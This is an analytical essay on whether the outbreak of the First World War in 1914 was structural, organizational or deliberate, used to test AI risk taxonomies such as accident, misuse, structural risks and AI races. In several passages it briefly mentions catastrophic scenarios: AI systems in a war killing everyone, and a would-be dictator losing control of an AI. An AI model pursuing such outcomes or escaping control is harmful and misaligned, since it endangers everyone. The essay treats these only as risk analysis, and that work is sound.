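| Deliberate | a is negative | Only a change in what war or peace is worth |

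The orders to mobilize look the same in all three cases, so they cannot show which reading is right. Leaders' responses to reassurance are more useful evidence. When the tsar cancelled general mobilization after a telegram from Wilhelm II, he behaved as the structural reading predicts, at least for that night. There is no comparable evidence for Germany because Russia never convincingly stood down.

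One state with a negative a is enough to produce a general war. If Copeland is right about Germany, France and Russia mobilized because they expected war within days. Even a country that strongly prefers peace mobilizes when p is close to 1. In that case, the structural reading fits France and Russia, but the deliberate reading fits Germany.

The sign of *a* does not show whether a government is acting from greed or fear. A government might want no conquests but expect peace now to bring a 60% chance of a later war, in which it would lose 15 on the same scale. Its expected loss from peace is then 9, while its loss from a war now, with a head start, is 6, so *a* is −3. This government chooses war knowingly, for defensive reasons. If it fears the later war because a rival is building railways, as in the "wasting asset" argument that Gavin describes, its motive is also structural. Jervis thinks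 German fears of a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable, while Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the forum, calls the threat hypothetical and ill-defined. Their disagreement affects how much we blame the Germans, but *a* is negative in either case.

The game also shows a weakness in the one-agent counterfactual. In the structural case with a threshold of one third, the effect of replacing one leader with somebody who will always wait depends on whether the other side knows about the change. If it doesn't know, it still mobilizes, and the peaceful leader suffers the worst outcome, b. If it does know, p falls to zero and there is no war. If both states have a negative a, replacing one leader never prevents the war, because the other attacks anyway. The test is supposed to indicate a structural cause when replacing one leader would not prevent the war, but that result is most certain when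 both states are aggressors.

If a is negative for both sides and c is positive, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Jervis says that when he teaches it in his introductory course on world politics, a student occasionally asks who put the players in this situation. He thinks this is a good question to ask about 1914. He suggests that Germany's behaviour after the assassination may have been reasonable for a country surrounded by enemies, but that its own earlier behaviour had helped to surround it. The payoffs treated as fixed in a game are partly the result of what the players did earlier.

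The model does not include bargaining. Trachtenberg points out that governments became interested in a settlement at the end of July largely because the danger of war had become real. Russia's partial mobilization frightened Bethmann into asking Austria-Hungary to negotiate, whereas in the game a rise in p only makes mobilizing more attractive. Military preparations can bring a compromise closer by showing that a government is serious. They can also convince its rival that it is better to fight now. Trachtenberg thinks nobody could have known beforehand which effect would be stronger.

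### Whether "does it fit?" is the right question

Clarke and Whittlestone, who treat structure mainly as a perspective, might object to testing 1914 against conditions. They define structural causes as incentives that make actors "more likely" to do something harmful, and likelihood is a matter of degree. In the game, faster trains can raise any state's b, whatever the sign of its a.

This approach removes most of the difficulties with the four conditions, but it makes the example too easy to defend. In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez observe that the war gives some support to many interpretations, and they quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that it offers enough data to suit any strategist's hypothesis. An analyst who looks for incentives in July 1914 will find some. To learn anything, the analyst has to follow Clarke and Whittlestone's recommendation and compare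 how much a change in incentives would have reduced the risk with how much other measures would have.

They also allow for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as everyone accepts that its boundaries are vague. In a later comment on the post, Clarke was less keen on the vocabulary as a whole. Clarke wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could name a risk after whichever cause is mostly to blame, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. The three causes roughly match the three readings of 1914. Incompetence is the closest match for organizational failure, but an organization can fail even when every officer in it does his job well.

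Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) by the kind of measure that would reduce them. They say the areas are not a categorization, since they overlap and leave gaps. Their overview describes structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault", while their definition depends on whether changing one person would have prevented the harm. These tests can give different results. One minister's refusal might have stopped the war even if several governments shared the blame, and replacing a minister who was at fault would not have prevented it if his successor had acted the same way.

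The label has practical effects even if it is not a category. The DeepMind paper leaves structural risks out of its scope because they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply, and because each may need its own approach. *TASRA* proposes the sensible standard that a taxonomy should reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions. Sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every risk but do neither. By that standard, calling 1914 structural is useful if it draws attention to remedies that people looking for someone to blame would miss, such as reducing the disadvantage of mobilizing second.

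### Krueger's attack on accidents and misuse

In January 2023, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, criticized the older division between accident and misuse on different grounds. He thinks most of the risk that AI will destroy humanity is structural, like climate change, and that both terms misdescribe it. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers. "Misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects people to act out of ordinary selfishness, accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He later explained that he objects mainly to treating the two terms as the only choices.

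This description fits many accounts of 1914 better than the 2019 passage does. Trachtenberg argues that few Russian leaders hoped for war but most would accept a confrontation over Serbia, and that the Germans were also prepared to risk war. The Russians tried to hide their early measures, which suggests they knew how dangerous these were. Taking them anyway would be recklessness, as in the Uber crash. Recklessness is worse than being trapped by a timetable but not as bad as planning a war of conquest.

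In the replies, several people dispute what "accident" means. John Wentworth associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes points out that Jimmy Carter's commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island", a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. Seb Farquhar thinks Krueger and Wentworth can both be right, because negligent but unintended harm lies between accident and misuse.

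Byrnes also defends the distinction for a practical reason. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody will order it to, so he needs a term for cases where the people who switched it on did not want that. But he then describes a case that fits neither category. Two countries at war each use an advanced AI system to help them win, and between them the systems kill everybody. Both systems pursued victory as the generals wanted, so nothing behaved in an unintended way, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. He agrees that accident and misuse are a bad pair of categories for risks on this scale. This case is the closest in the exchange to July 1914, although nobody mentions that crisis. Krueger answers that the designers could hardly have intended everyone's death, and that it is best to think of intentions as incomplete specifications.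 Mobilization plans were also incomplete, since they specified where the armies should be in two weeks but not what the neighbours would do.

Rob Bensinger proposes a rule for cases that involve both misuse and accident. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AI system and loses control of it, the disaster counts as an accident, because what they wanted no longer matters. This is sensible when every failure ends the same way. Applied to 1914, the rule would make the war an accident even if Germany had planned a conquest, since its plan for a quick victory failed. Few historians would accept this, because the German government's aims affected whom it attacked and when it was willing to stop.

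Krueger conceded to Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, that "structural" can sound like an excuse. He worried that the term "accident" would lead people to conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives against being careful. The tsar faced such an incentive when his generals objected to partial mobilization, the more careful course.

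## The case for reading 1914 as organizational failure

The tsar's generals objected to partial mobilization largely because the Russian army had no workable plan for it. Nicholas II and Sazonov wanted to pressure Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, but their staff could not give them a way to do it. Some scholars attribute much of the July crisis to organizational routines, the standing plans and procedures that limit the options an organization can offer its leaders.

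The argument for organizational failure starts from the fact that general staffs wrote the war plans to win a war, not to help a government avoid one. The plans therefore lacked options that political leaders wanted in July 1914. Those leaders knew too little about the plans to notice the gaps in time, and had too little control over the officers who could have filled them. On this reading, the rigidity came from the armies, not the railways. This conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the same railways could have served more flexible plans.

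Levy (1986), *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, is a central work here. In his chapter on July 1914 for Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, Levy cites the earlier article for the claim that once Russia ordered general mobilization, the alliances and existing plans led at once to a German decision for war. He also cites it on how little political leaders understood about mobilization and on where the plans came from.

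### The missing options

In *War Planning 1914*, Hamilton and Herwig would expect a modern state to keep several contingency plans ready. Germany had a separate plan for deploying its army in the east until Moltke cancelled it in 1913. Oliver Stein's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, in 1914-1918-online, explains that the cancellation in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without first fighting France. On 1 August 1914, a misleading report from London led Wilhelm II to hope that Britain and France would stay out, and he asked Moltke to send the army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a deployment.

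The cancelled plan is the best evidence for the unstated premise. German trains could have carried a large army east, and the staff had once worked out how. The timetables were too complex to change on the day, but the emperor needed a last-minute change only because the staff had dropped the eastern plan the year before.

Stein traces the haste at Liège to a decision that looked prudent. Schlieffen had meant to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke chose not to invade the Netherlands so that Germany, if blockaded in a long war, could keep trading through a neutral neighbour. This left his army a narrower corridor, so he had to plan an early surprise attack on Liège, and that plan shortened the time for diplomacy before any war.

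Bethmann knew that the army planned to seize Liège, but according to Levy's chapter, he learned only on 31 July that the invasion of Belgium had to begin on the third day of mobilization. The emperor and the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, knew even less. For most of the crisis, the chancellor was trying to keep Britain neutral without knowing how soon his own army would march into a country whose neutrality Britain had promised to uphold. Levy thinks Bethmann might well have acted differently if he had known.

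Partial mobilization would have disrupted Russia's railways and delayed an orderly general mobilization against Germany for months, but Sazonov regarded it as a usable and controllable way to put pressure on Austria-Hungary. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, had held his post for only five months, did not know the details and failed to warn Sazonov. Jagow made matters worse on 27 July by assuring the British and French ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. Albertini had no doubt that Sazonov would have delayed if he had understood all this.

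Levy argues that Russia could have waited several more days to mobilize without harming its interests in the Balkans, but that neither Sazonov nor his generals saw this. Austria-Hungary could not invade Serbia until 12 August, and the more deeply its army became involved there, the weaker it would be against Russia. Russia's leaders lacked knowledge of another country's timetable, and tighter civilian control of their own army would not have supplied it. Levy also doubts that a delay would have prevented the war, because without an early Russian move, Grey might not have issued the warning that led Bethmann to restrain Austria-Hungary.

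The Austro-Hungarian army is the hardest case to explain as organizational failure, because its staff had planned for flexibility. Conrad assigned 30 divisions to the Russian front and 10 to the Balkans, and kept another 12 that could go to either. Once those 12 had left for Serbia, he could not easily bring them back. Levy attributes this to the empire's poor railways, the inherent difficulty of a war on two fronts and the lack of early German help. Some historians add that Vienna had no plan for occupying only Belgrade, which would have made it harder to accept a halt there. If they are right, the staff was responsible for that gap, but better staff work could have made it only somewhat easier to bring back the 12 divisions.

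### What civilians knew and what they controlled

Levy quotes Albertini as saying that the political leaders "had no knowledge of what mobilization actually was". This is a little too sweeping for Germany, whose civilian leaders had known for years that the army would go through Belgium but did not know the timing. According to a blogger's 2021 summary of Snyder (1984), *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the earlier chancellor Bernhard von Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned of the plan to go through Belgium. Jagow later raised the question again and dropped it after a memorandum from Moltke.

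The claim that civilians lacked control is weaker still. Stein describes the General Staff as the weakest of the German army's main authorities in peacetime. The War Ministry set the army's size and equipment, and it followed the chancellor's wishes. Political leaders also turned down the staff's requests for a preventive war, and Schlieffen probably lost his post for making one in 1905. But the same leaders approved the operational plans. Stein concludes that they voluntarily submitted to the military in this one area, so oversight was missing because civilians chose not to exercise it. On this account, the German government was at least as responsible for the failure as its army.

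Herwig writes that civilian ministers, in turn, kept their diplomatic arrangements from the military in almost every country, sometimes because they thought the officers incompetent. Italy's chief of staff, Alberto Pollio, did not know what his country's treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary required. As late as April 1914 he offered the Austrians Italian troops for a war against Russia and Serbia, but Italy stayed neutral when war came. Parliamentary control of the army would not have prevented this, because the politicians were withholding the information.

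The German generals did not simply take over during the crisis. On 29 July Falkenhayn wanted to proclaim a "threatening danger of war", a step short of mobilization, but Moltke would not support him. When the generals pressed for it together the next day, Bethmann refused. That evening he asked Vienna to accept the halt in Belgrade, then suspended the request within about two hours. Albertini sees the generals' growing influence in this reversal, though Trachtenberg disagrees. Bethmann agreed to mobilize only after news of Russia's general mobilization arrived. Until then, the plans had limited his options without forcing him to act.

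### Why armies preferred to attack

Snyder's article gives a reason to expect missing options, though they could also be simple oversights. He argues that attacking suits armies as institutions. Officers train for war and come to expect it, so they would rather strike before a rival grows stronger. An attacker chooses the time and place, so its staff has less to improvise. Diplomats have little to do once an offensive begins, and an army that promises a short, easy victory gains prestige and support. Snyder thinks armies generally share this preference and that it did the most harm where civilians could not restrain it. His book *The Ideology of the Offensive* argues that such biases encourage offensive postures even when the motive is self-defence.

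His most striking evidence is a war game the German staff ran in 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained that the Schlieffen Plan gave it too little help against Russia. The game tested a full attack in the east, and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine before the Germans could take Moscow. This seemed to confirm that Germany had to attack France first. But the staff had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and given the German defenders unrealistically few men. Earlier games had shown that even a small German force could hold the French off.

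Moltke cancelled the eastern plan the year after this game. The timing does not prove a connection, but a staff that rigs its own tests is unlikely to discover that another plan would work. In the mobilization game's terms, German leaders would have lacked an option and had false estimates of the costs.

France and Russia adopted offensive doctrines only around 1910 to 1912, decades after their armies began using railways, so railways alone cannot explain the change. Snyder connects the change in France to a dispute over the length of military service. Republican politicians distrusted the officer corps, especially after the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason in the Dreyfus Affair, and they shortened conscripts' service. Both sides agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence, so officers who wanted longer service had a reason to argue for attack.

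General Victor-Constant Michel, then France's commander-in-chief, proposed using reservists in a defensive line along the Belgian border. Joffre and other senior officers discredited the proposal, and Michel lost his post in 1911. Joffre succeeded him and won a return to three-year military service in 1913. In 1914 the Germans attacked through Belgium, the route Michel had wanted to defend.

Yuri Danilov of the Russian general staff wanted to attack Germany, while Mikhail Alekseev, who was responsible for the Austrian front, wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both had powerful supporters and no civilian could choose between them, so the army adopted both offensives without enough troops for either. This is a clear organizational failure, but it concerns how Russia fought more than how the war began.

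Snyder gives less weight than Van Evera to the fear of mobilizing a day or two late. He points out that armies assembled far enough behind the frontier to be safe from a surprise attack, and that governments did not race to mobilize when Austria-Hungary issued its ultimatum. He makes a partial exception for Russia, which wanted to stop Germany from striking France first. If he is right, the time pressure at the centre of the railway example was mostly weak, and the danger came from what the plans committed an army to do once a government activated them.

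Officers could have come to favour attack without any institutional bias, which is a difficulty for Snyder. They had studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which the Japanese attacked, suffered enormous losses and won. Stein writes that this seemed to confirm the belief in the offensive, and that the German army responded sensibly to the war's other lessons, for example by adding heavy artillery. The doctrine could therefore have been an honest mistake about a recent war. The rigged war games are harder to explain that way, so they are better evidence of bias than the doctrine is.

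### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan accepts that armies have an interest in attacking but denies that this explains their plans. According to the same blogger's summary of Sagan (1986), *1914 Revisited*, he thinks Snyder and others exaggerate how likely the offensives were to fail, since the Germans came close to taking Paris in September 1914. He also objects that no period simply favours defence, because periods differ in how large an advantage in numbers an attacker needs to win a particular battle.

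Sagan mainly argues that offensives served political purposes. An army that can only defend its own border cannot do much for an ally elsewhere. Russia had to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, and France had to attack Germany to protect Russia. Sagan concedes that defensive doctrines would have greatly reduced the incentive to strike first and would probably have kept the crisis from escalating. But they would also have left exposed allies without protection. France had a defensive strategy in 1938 and 1939, and could do little to help its eastern European allies against Hitler.

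This reply fits France and Russia better than Germany. The German plan did little to protect Austria-Hungary in the first weeks of a war. Sagan explains the plan by the opportunities German planners saw in Russia's slow mobilization, the exposed railway junction at Liège, and the chance that Britain would stay out. These are good strategic reasons to prefer attacking in the west, but they do not explain why the staff kept no eastern plan in reserve.

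One of Sagan's observations actually supports the organizational reading. Germany's political leaders assumed that Britain would stay neutral, while the army planned for British entry and hurried its attack to limit what British troops could do. Each course made some sense alone, but the combination was disastrous because a rapid invasion of Belgium was the surest way to lose the neutrality the politicians were counting on. Stein notes that only the emperor could coordinate military and political strategy, and that he was completely incapable of doing so.

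Sagan also agrees that once the offensives began, politicians could not pull back when their assumptions proved wrong. He and Snyder therefore disagree mostly about why the plans existed, which affects how to classify the war. If governments wanted offensives to protect their allies, the cause lies in the alliances, and the explanation is structural. If they wanted territory, the war looks more like a deliberate choice. The failure is mainly organizational only if the staffs preferred attack for reasons of their own. Both men were also arguing about nuclear strategy in the 1980s. Snyder used 1914 to warn about the Soviet army's offensive doctrine, while Sagan used it to defend American plans to strike an enemy's nuclear forces.

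### Armies that copied each other

A defender of the structural reading can accept all this evidence and still ask why several armies had such similar preferences. Snyder's partial answer is that officers in different countries drew on the same limited military literature and imitated armies they respected. Politicians were also more willing to listen to officers in tense years. If competition spread these routines, better oversight in one country might not have lasted, because its generals would have warned that rivals were getting ahead.

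Snyder's evidence, however, is mostly about imitation, whereas the structural reply requires competitive pressure to keep up. If an army copied Prussia only because Prussia won in 1870, a well-informed minister could tell it to stop, but an army that had to match a rival's speed or lose the war could not safely stop.

The most dangerous routine was unique to Germany, the only great power whose mobilization included an attack on a neutral neighbour. Geography explains part of the difference, because Germany had a hostile great power on each side. But the same threat was compatible with at least two very different plans. Moltke's uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had considered a two-front war inevitable and had proposed to divide the army equally between the fronts and stand on the defensive. After Schlieffen took over in 1891, the staff refused to consider this plan.

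Levy's 2005 chapter is closer to the structural view than one might expect from the title of his 1986 article. He agrees that the mobilization plans, and confusion about them, helped the crisis escalate. But he calls it "spurious" to infer that the plans were the war's primary cause. Armies had adopted them long before July, influenced by alliances, beliefs about attack, bureaucratic compromises and assumptions about each power's interests.

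The alliance between France and Russia gave Germany a two-front problem, the German staff answered it with a plan to attack through Belgium, and the plan helped to bring Britain into the war. This differs slightly from a spurious relationship, in which two things occur together only because a third causes both. If the alliance caused part of the harm through the plan, a better plan would still have reduced the harm. The organizational reading is most convincing where a staff added dangers that the alliances did not require. Dropping the eastern plan added such a danger, but the general wish to mobilize quickly probably did not.

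### Accident, organization or race

The organizational reading puts 1914 closer to the accident category in the 2019 scheme, with a general staff in place of the incautious engineer. The label is defensible because a system's behaviour can count as an accident if its users did not intend it, even when its designers did. The German staff designed the plan and got what it intended, but Bethmann, who was in effect the plan's user, learned on 31 July that it would do something he had not expected.

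Better oversight in one state could have helped, which is a reason to doubt that the failure was structural. If the German government had insisted in 1913 on keeping the eastern plan up to date, it could have mobilized against Russia alone. France would probably have mobilized anyway, since Herwig notes that its alliance with Russia called for this once Germany did. But the German army would not have had to enter Belgium within days, and Britain would have had less reason to fight. Oversight would have done more to limit the war than to prevent it. It might even have made war more likely, because a chancellor who believed he could fight only Russia might have supported Austria-Hungary more readily.

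An accident need not be the fault of a single organization. William Thompson's chapter in Goertz and Levy's book treats the war as a "system accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for unpredictable events in complex systems. Thompson's system is the set of rivalries among the European states, which interacted in 1914 in ways that nobody could foresee. On that view, no single general staff or government could have prevented the war by doing its own job better.

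*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates organizational failure from competition. It lists four sources of risk: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. In an AI race, competitive pressure drives states or companies to deploy AI unsafely, although this is in nobody's interest. The paper labels this cause "environmental/structural". Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them, and the paper labels these "accidental".

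The paper's historical examples help show how it separates organizational risks from races. It lists Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as organizational disasters, but discusses the Ford Pinto under races. Ford was losing customers to imported cars and planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in 25 months. It delivered the car ahead of schedule with a dangerously placed fuel tank. People inside one firm made that mistake, so the Pinto could also have served as an example of organizational risk, but Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize the competition that caused the hurry.

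Historians face the same choice with July 1914. The paper also discusses connections between the four sources of risk, so they could cite both organizational failure and rivalry, but they would still have to decide which contributed more. To classify the war mainly under organizational risks, they would have to show that a better-run staff facing the same rivals would have planned more safely. The elder Moltke's defensive proposal is some evidence of this for Germany. In Russia, a competent staff could have prepared a partial mobilization, but it would also have had to keep the army ready to face Germany. Poor planning may explain why the tsar had no good partial option, but the lack of one mattered so much because of the rivalry with Germany.

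## The case for reading 1914 as deliberate choice

Some historians and political scientists argue that the leaders of 1914 knew roughly what mobilization would lead to, that they had time and chances to stop, and that some of them preferred war to any settlement they were likely to get. If so, leaders used the timetables to carry out decisions they had made themselves. Those who blame either pressure from rivals or badly made plans assume instead that the leaders would rather have avoided the war.

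Not everyone who rejects the timetable thesis accepts this whole argument. In the early 1990s, Trachtenberg argued against the idea of an inadvertent war in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* and in a longer essay that Schuker summarizes in the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues. He found no country in which generals had forced politicians to act by citing the needs of the schedule. But much of his own contribution to the forum criticizes the claim that Germany was mainly to blame, so a writer who quotes him against the timetable thesis should not assume that he blames Berlin.

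### What leaders knew

Hamilton and Herwig (2004) write in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* that a group of perhaps five to ten people in each great power chose war, and that all these groups recognized that their choice could widen the conflict. An explanation of the war should therefore centre on what those people knew and wanted. They examine the alliances this way and conclude that no treaty dictated any of the decisions for war. The same approach suits the railway schedules, which help to explain the war only if they influenced the people who decided.

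Trachtenberg thinks the logic of the German plan was common knowledge. About a week before Russia's general mobilization, Bethmann predicted that if war came, a hasty Russian mobilization would cause it. He said Germany could then hardly go on talking, because it would "have to strike immediately". On 29 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that mobilization in Russia, unlike in western Europe, was far from meaning war. He was defending a partial mobilization, but the remark shows that he understood the difference a day before the tsar's final order. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army prepared.

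The leaders knew the general danger, but a leader who knows that general mobilization probably means war can still misjudge the smaller steps that lead to it. Levy showed that Sazonov did not know a partial mobilization would disrupt a general one, and that Bethmann learned very late how soon the German army would enter Belgium. The claim that leaders knew what they were doing is therefore more convincing for 30 July than for the first Russian measures five days earlier.

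### Time and chances to stop

Schuker summarizes civilian control of the military in each country. In Britain the soldiers had no political role and the cabinet decided. In France, Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, refused in 1912 to approve Joffre's plan to advance into Belgium if the Germans came that way, because it would alienate Britain. When the Russian chief of staff told Nicholas II that nobody could stop a mobilization, the tsar replied, "stop it all the same". On 1 August, after the misleading report from London, Wilhelm II could not get an eastern deployment because the staff no longer had a plan for one. But he told Moltke to hold up the advance in the west, and Moltke had to comply until a correction arrived.

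Hamilton and Herwig point out that the tsar and the emperor both said no to war during the crisis, but the men around them changed their minds. With so few people deciding, weak nerves or bad information could easily have led to other choices. This is a problem for a structural reading, because it suggests that replacing one person might have mattered a great deal.

A much longer pause had occurred in the winter of 1912–13. According to Copeland, Austria-Hungary and Russia kept forces mobilized or at high readiness on their common border from December to March, and Germany did not mobilize in response. Neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had called up its whole army, so Germany's plan was not yet in danger. Still, the standoff lasted about three months without a war, while Berlin was holding Vienna back.

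Trachtenberg gives two reasons to doubt that railway timetables caused the war. The first is that there was little diplomacy for the timetables to interrupt. On 27 July Sazonov spoke of building a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary and of teaching Serbia a lesson that would spare its sovereignty, but at about the same time he told his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure to be moderate. No government worked out terms that might have satisfied both Vienna and St Petersburg. The week between the ultimatum to Serbia and the Russian mobilization order may have been too short to do so, but that excuses Russia and France better than Germany and Austria-Hungary, which had been discussing action against Serbia since early July.

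His other argument is theoretical. The danger of war had made Bethmann negotiate, so we cannot assume that the talks would have continued without the mobilizations. The timetable thesis leaves out this link because it treats military preparation as a separate process that overwhelmed diplomacy.

Trachtenberg hedges his rejection of the thesis, however. He calls the argument that Russia's general mobilization cut off a likely agreement "largely correct", but warns against taking it too far. Of the two scholars who respond to him in the forum, Copeland praises him for disposing of the myth that schedules forced leaders into war, while Schuker complains that he has brought the railway timetables back. They are probably reacting to different claims. Trachtenberg denies that the army's schedules overrode the politicians, but he accepts that diplomats had almost no time left once politicians had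 ordered general mobilization. The 2019 article calls the railways a contributing factor, which requires only something like this weaker claim.

### Whether Germany preferred war

Copeland asks what each government wanted most and what it would have settled for. He ranks five outcomes and argues that Trachtenberg's account implies a different ranking for Germany than his own.

| Ranking | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
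|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, as Copeland reads Trachtenberg | Local Balkan war | Negotiated peace | Existing peace | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |
| Germany, in Copeland's own view | Continental war with allies | Local Balkan war | Negotiated peace | Existing peace | Continental war without allies |
| Russia and France, as Copeland reads Trachtenberg | Negotiated peace | Existing peace | Local Balkan war | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |

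The two German rankings differ only in where they place a continental war with allies, which Copeland moves from fourth to first. In the version he attributes to Trachtenberg, Germany was playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In Copeland's version, Germany wanted a continental war more than any other outcome, as long as Austria-Hungary fought on its side. This corresponds to the case in the mobilization game where mobilizing first is a benefit in itself.

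Copeland first asks why Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in 1912–13 but pushed it forward in 1914. In February 1913 Bethmann warned Vienna that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and wrote that forcing the issue would be a grave mistake when better conditions might be coming. Copeland thinks Germany was waiting to finish its army programme and widen the Kiel Canal, and that by July 1914 Bethmann must have expected Russia to fight. Trachtenberg replies that a chancellor who wanted to restrain an ally would naturally stress the danger of Russian intervention. He also cites a diary entry on a meeting on 5 July 1914, where German leaders generally thought Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary acted quickly.

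On 8 July Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, recorded in his diary the chancellor's view that Germany could win if war came "from the East". If the tsar or France chose peace, Germany "still" had the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland argues that the word "still" shows Bethmann considered diplomatic success only second best. This argument relies heavily on one word, and Bethmann may just have been reassuring himself that he could live with either result.

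The evidence from the last days of the crisis is stronger. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing and threatened to mobilize if it refused. The ultimatum did not mention war, but Germany declared war the next day. Germany did not expect fighting with Russia to begin for weeks, and Copeland can find no military reason for declaring war so soon. He rejects the explanation that Germany was following international law, since it invaded Belgium three days later without regard for that law. He concludes that Berlin wanted to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute agreement.

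He adds two remarks from those days. A German Foreign Office official reportedly admitted that his government's only fear was that Russia would back down at the last moment. On 1 August, when it seemed that France might stay neutral, Moltke said that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Neither remark is conclusive. The official's words passed through a neutral diplomat to the British ambassador in St Petersburg, who published them in 1923, and Moltke may have been speaking in exasperation after the emperor upset his plans. But the remarks are hard to reconcile with a purely structural reading, in which frightened German leaders should have welcomed a Russian retreat.

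This evidence makes it fairly likely that by 31 July some men in Berlin no longer wanted to avoid war. But Copeland needs to show that they had wanted a general war since the start of the month. If German leaders came to want war only after Russia had mobilized, they behaved much as the structural reading predicts.

The political scientist Keir Lieber reached a conclusion close to Copeland's in a 2007 article on the new history of the war. He argued that German leaders knowingly provoked the war to dominate the continent, and that they expected it to be long and bloody. He denied that they attacked because they feared an enemy would move first. He was criticising theories of the security dilemma and of offence and defence, which scholars had developed partly from this war.

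Trachtenberg reports some of the same evidence about German expectations. Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", and some later studies by his staff doubted that Germany could surround and destroy the French army. If the generals expected a war of years, losing two days at the start should have worried them less than the railway example suggests. But they could have seen a fast opening as their only chance of avoiding that long war, in which case every day would have mattered.

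### Schuker's defence of Fischer

Fritz Fischer argued that the German government decided in early July 1914 to use the assassination to start a war against France and Russia, as part of a longer drive for world power. Trachtenberg checked some of the documents behind this claim and found serious problems. Fischer quoted Bethmann as saying on 30 July that Austria-Hungary had forced Russia to mobilize and that Russia did not want war. The quotation seemed to show that Germany used Russia's general mobilization as a pretext. But Bethmann was talking about the partial mobilization, since Berlin had not yet heard of the general one. He was also summarizing Sazonov's explanation, which he did not fully share. Later historians repeated Fischer's version.

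Another dispute concerns a letter that Jagow, the foreign secretary, sent to his ambassador in London on 18 July. In Fischer's paraphrase, Jagow wrote that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that this was the best moment for it. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow did not mention such a struggle in the letter. Jagow argued that Russia was unready and would therefore want to avoid war, so the conflict with Serbia might stay local. Schuker thinks Fischer's reading was fair, because Jagow also wrote that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany must not shrink from one if the opportunity came. Trachtenberg is right about the wording, and Schuker is right that Jagow was prepared to fight. The letter is good evidence that Germany accepted the risk of a general war, but not that it preferred one.

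Schuker also asks readers to consider how Fischer worked. In the late 1950s, Fischer went through a huge quantity of newly opened files with a secretary and one main assistant, often in primitive conditions in East Germany. Schuker considers Fischer's errors small and thinks later discoveries support the thesis. These discoveries include letters in which Riezler told his fiancée that the war was not exactly intended, but that Bethmann had taken it into account and that it broke out at the most favourable moment.

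These letters are better evidence of a calculated risk than of a plan. Schuker himself writes that it would be more correct to say Bethmann "ran the risk of war" to split Germany's opponents. He and Trachtenberg are therefore closer on German conduct than their tone suggests. They disagree much more about whether Russia and France behaved in the same way.

Trachtenberg finds striking parallels in Paris. On 30 July Édouard de Castelnau, one of France's most senior generals, wrote that France would never find a better strategic occasion. On 6 August President Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation. Schuker answers that the French army had little political influence, and that a country of 41 million people would hardly choose to attack a more industrialized one of 68 million.

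Copeland answers that preferring war now to war later means something different when the other side has already made war certain. Germany had declared war on France three days before Poincaré's remark. Copeland also mentions that France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the frontier to show Britain that it was not the aggressor. The withdrawal is relevant to the railway example too. Joffre had warned of losing ten to twelve miles for each day's delay, yet his government voluntarily gave up about six miles for a diplomatic advantage, so it evidently did not feel that it had to be first in all circumstances.

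### Choice under pressure

A defender of the structural reading can accept most of this, because people who choose knowingly still respond to incentives. Trachtenberg prefers to see history as a process in which states react to each other, more from fear than from greed. He argues that a government that ruled out war altogether would have put itself at its rivals' mercy, so "it is the system itself that creates this dilemma". Copeland's ranking is also compatible with structural causes, because it describes what Germany wanted but doesn't explain why.

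It is harder to tell how much pressure leaders felt. On 30 July Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that all the governments were peaceable but that control had been lost and the stone had started rolling. Schuker discounts this as a semi-public statement meant to reach the Social Democrats, whose support the government needed. He trusts the diary of a Bavarian general who saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the War Ministry when news of Russia's mobilization arrived. Private diaries are usually more candid than official statements, but this one describes the mood of soldiers, who had not made the decision.

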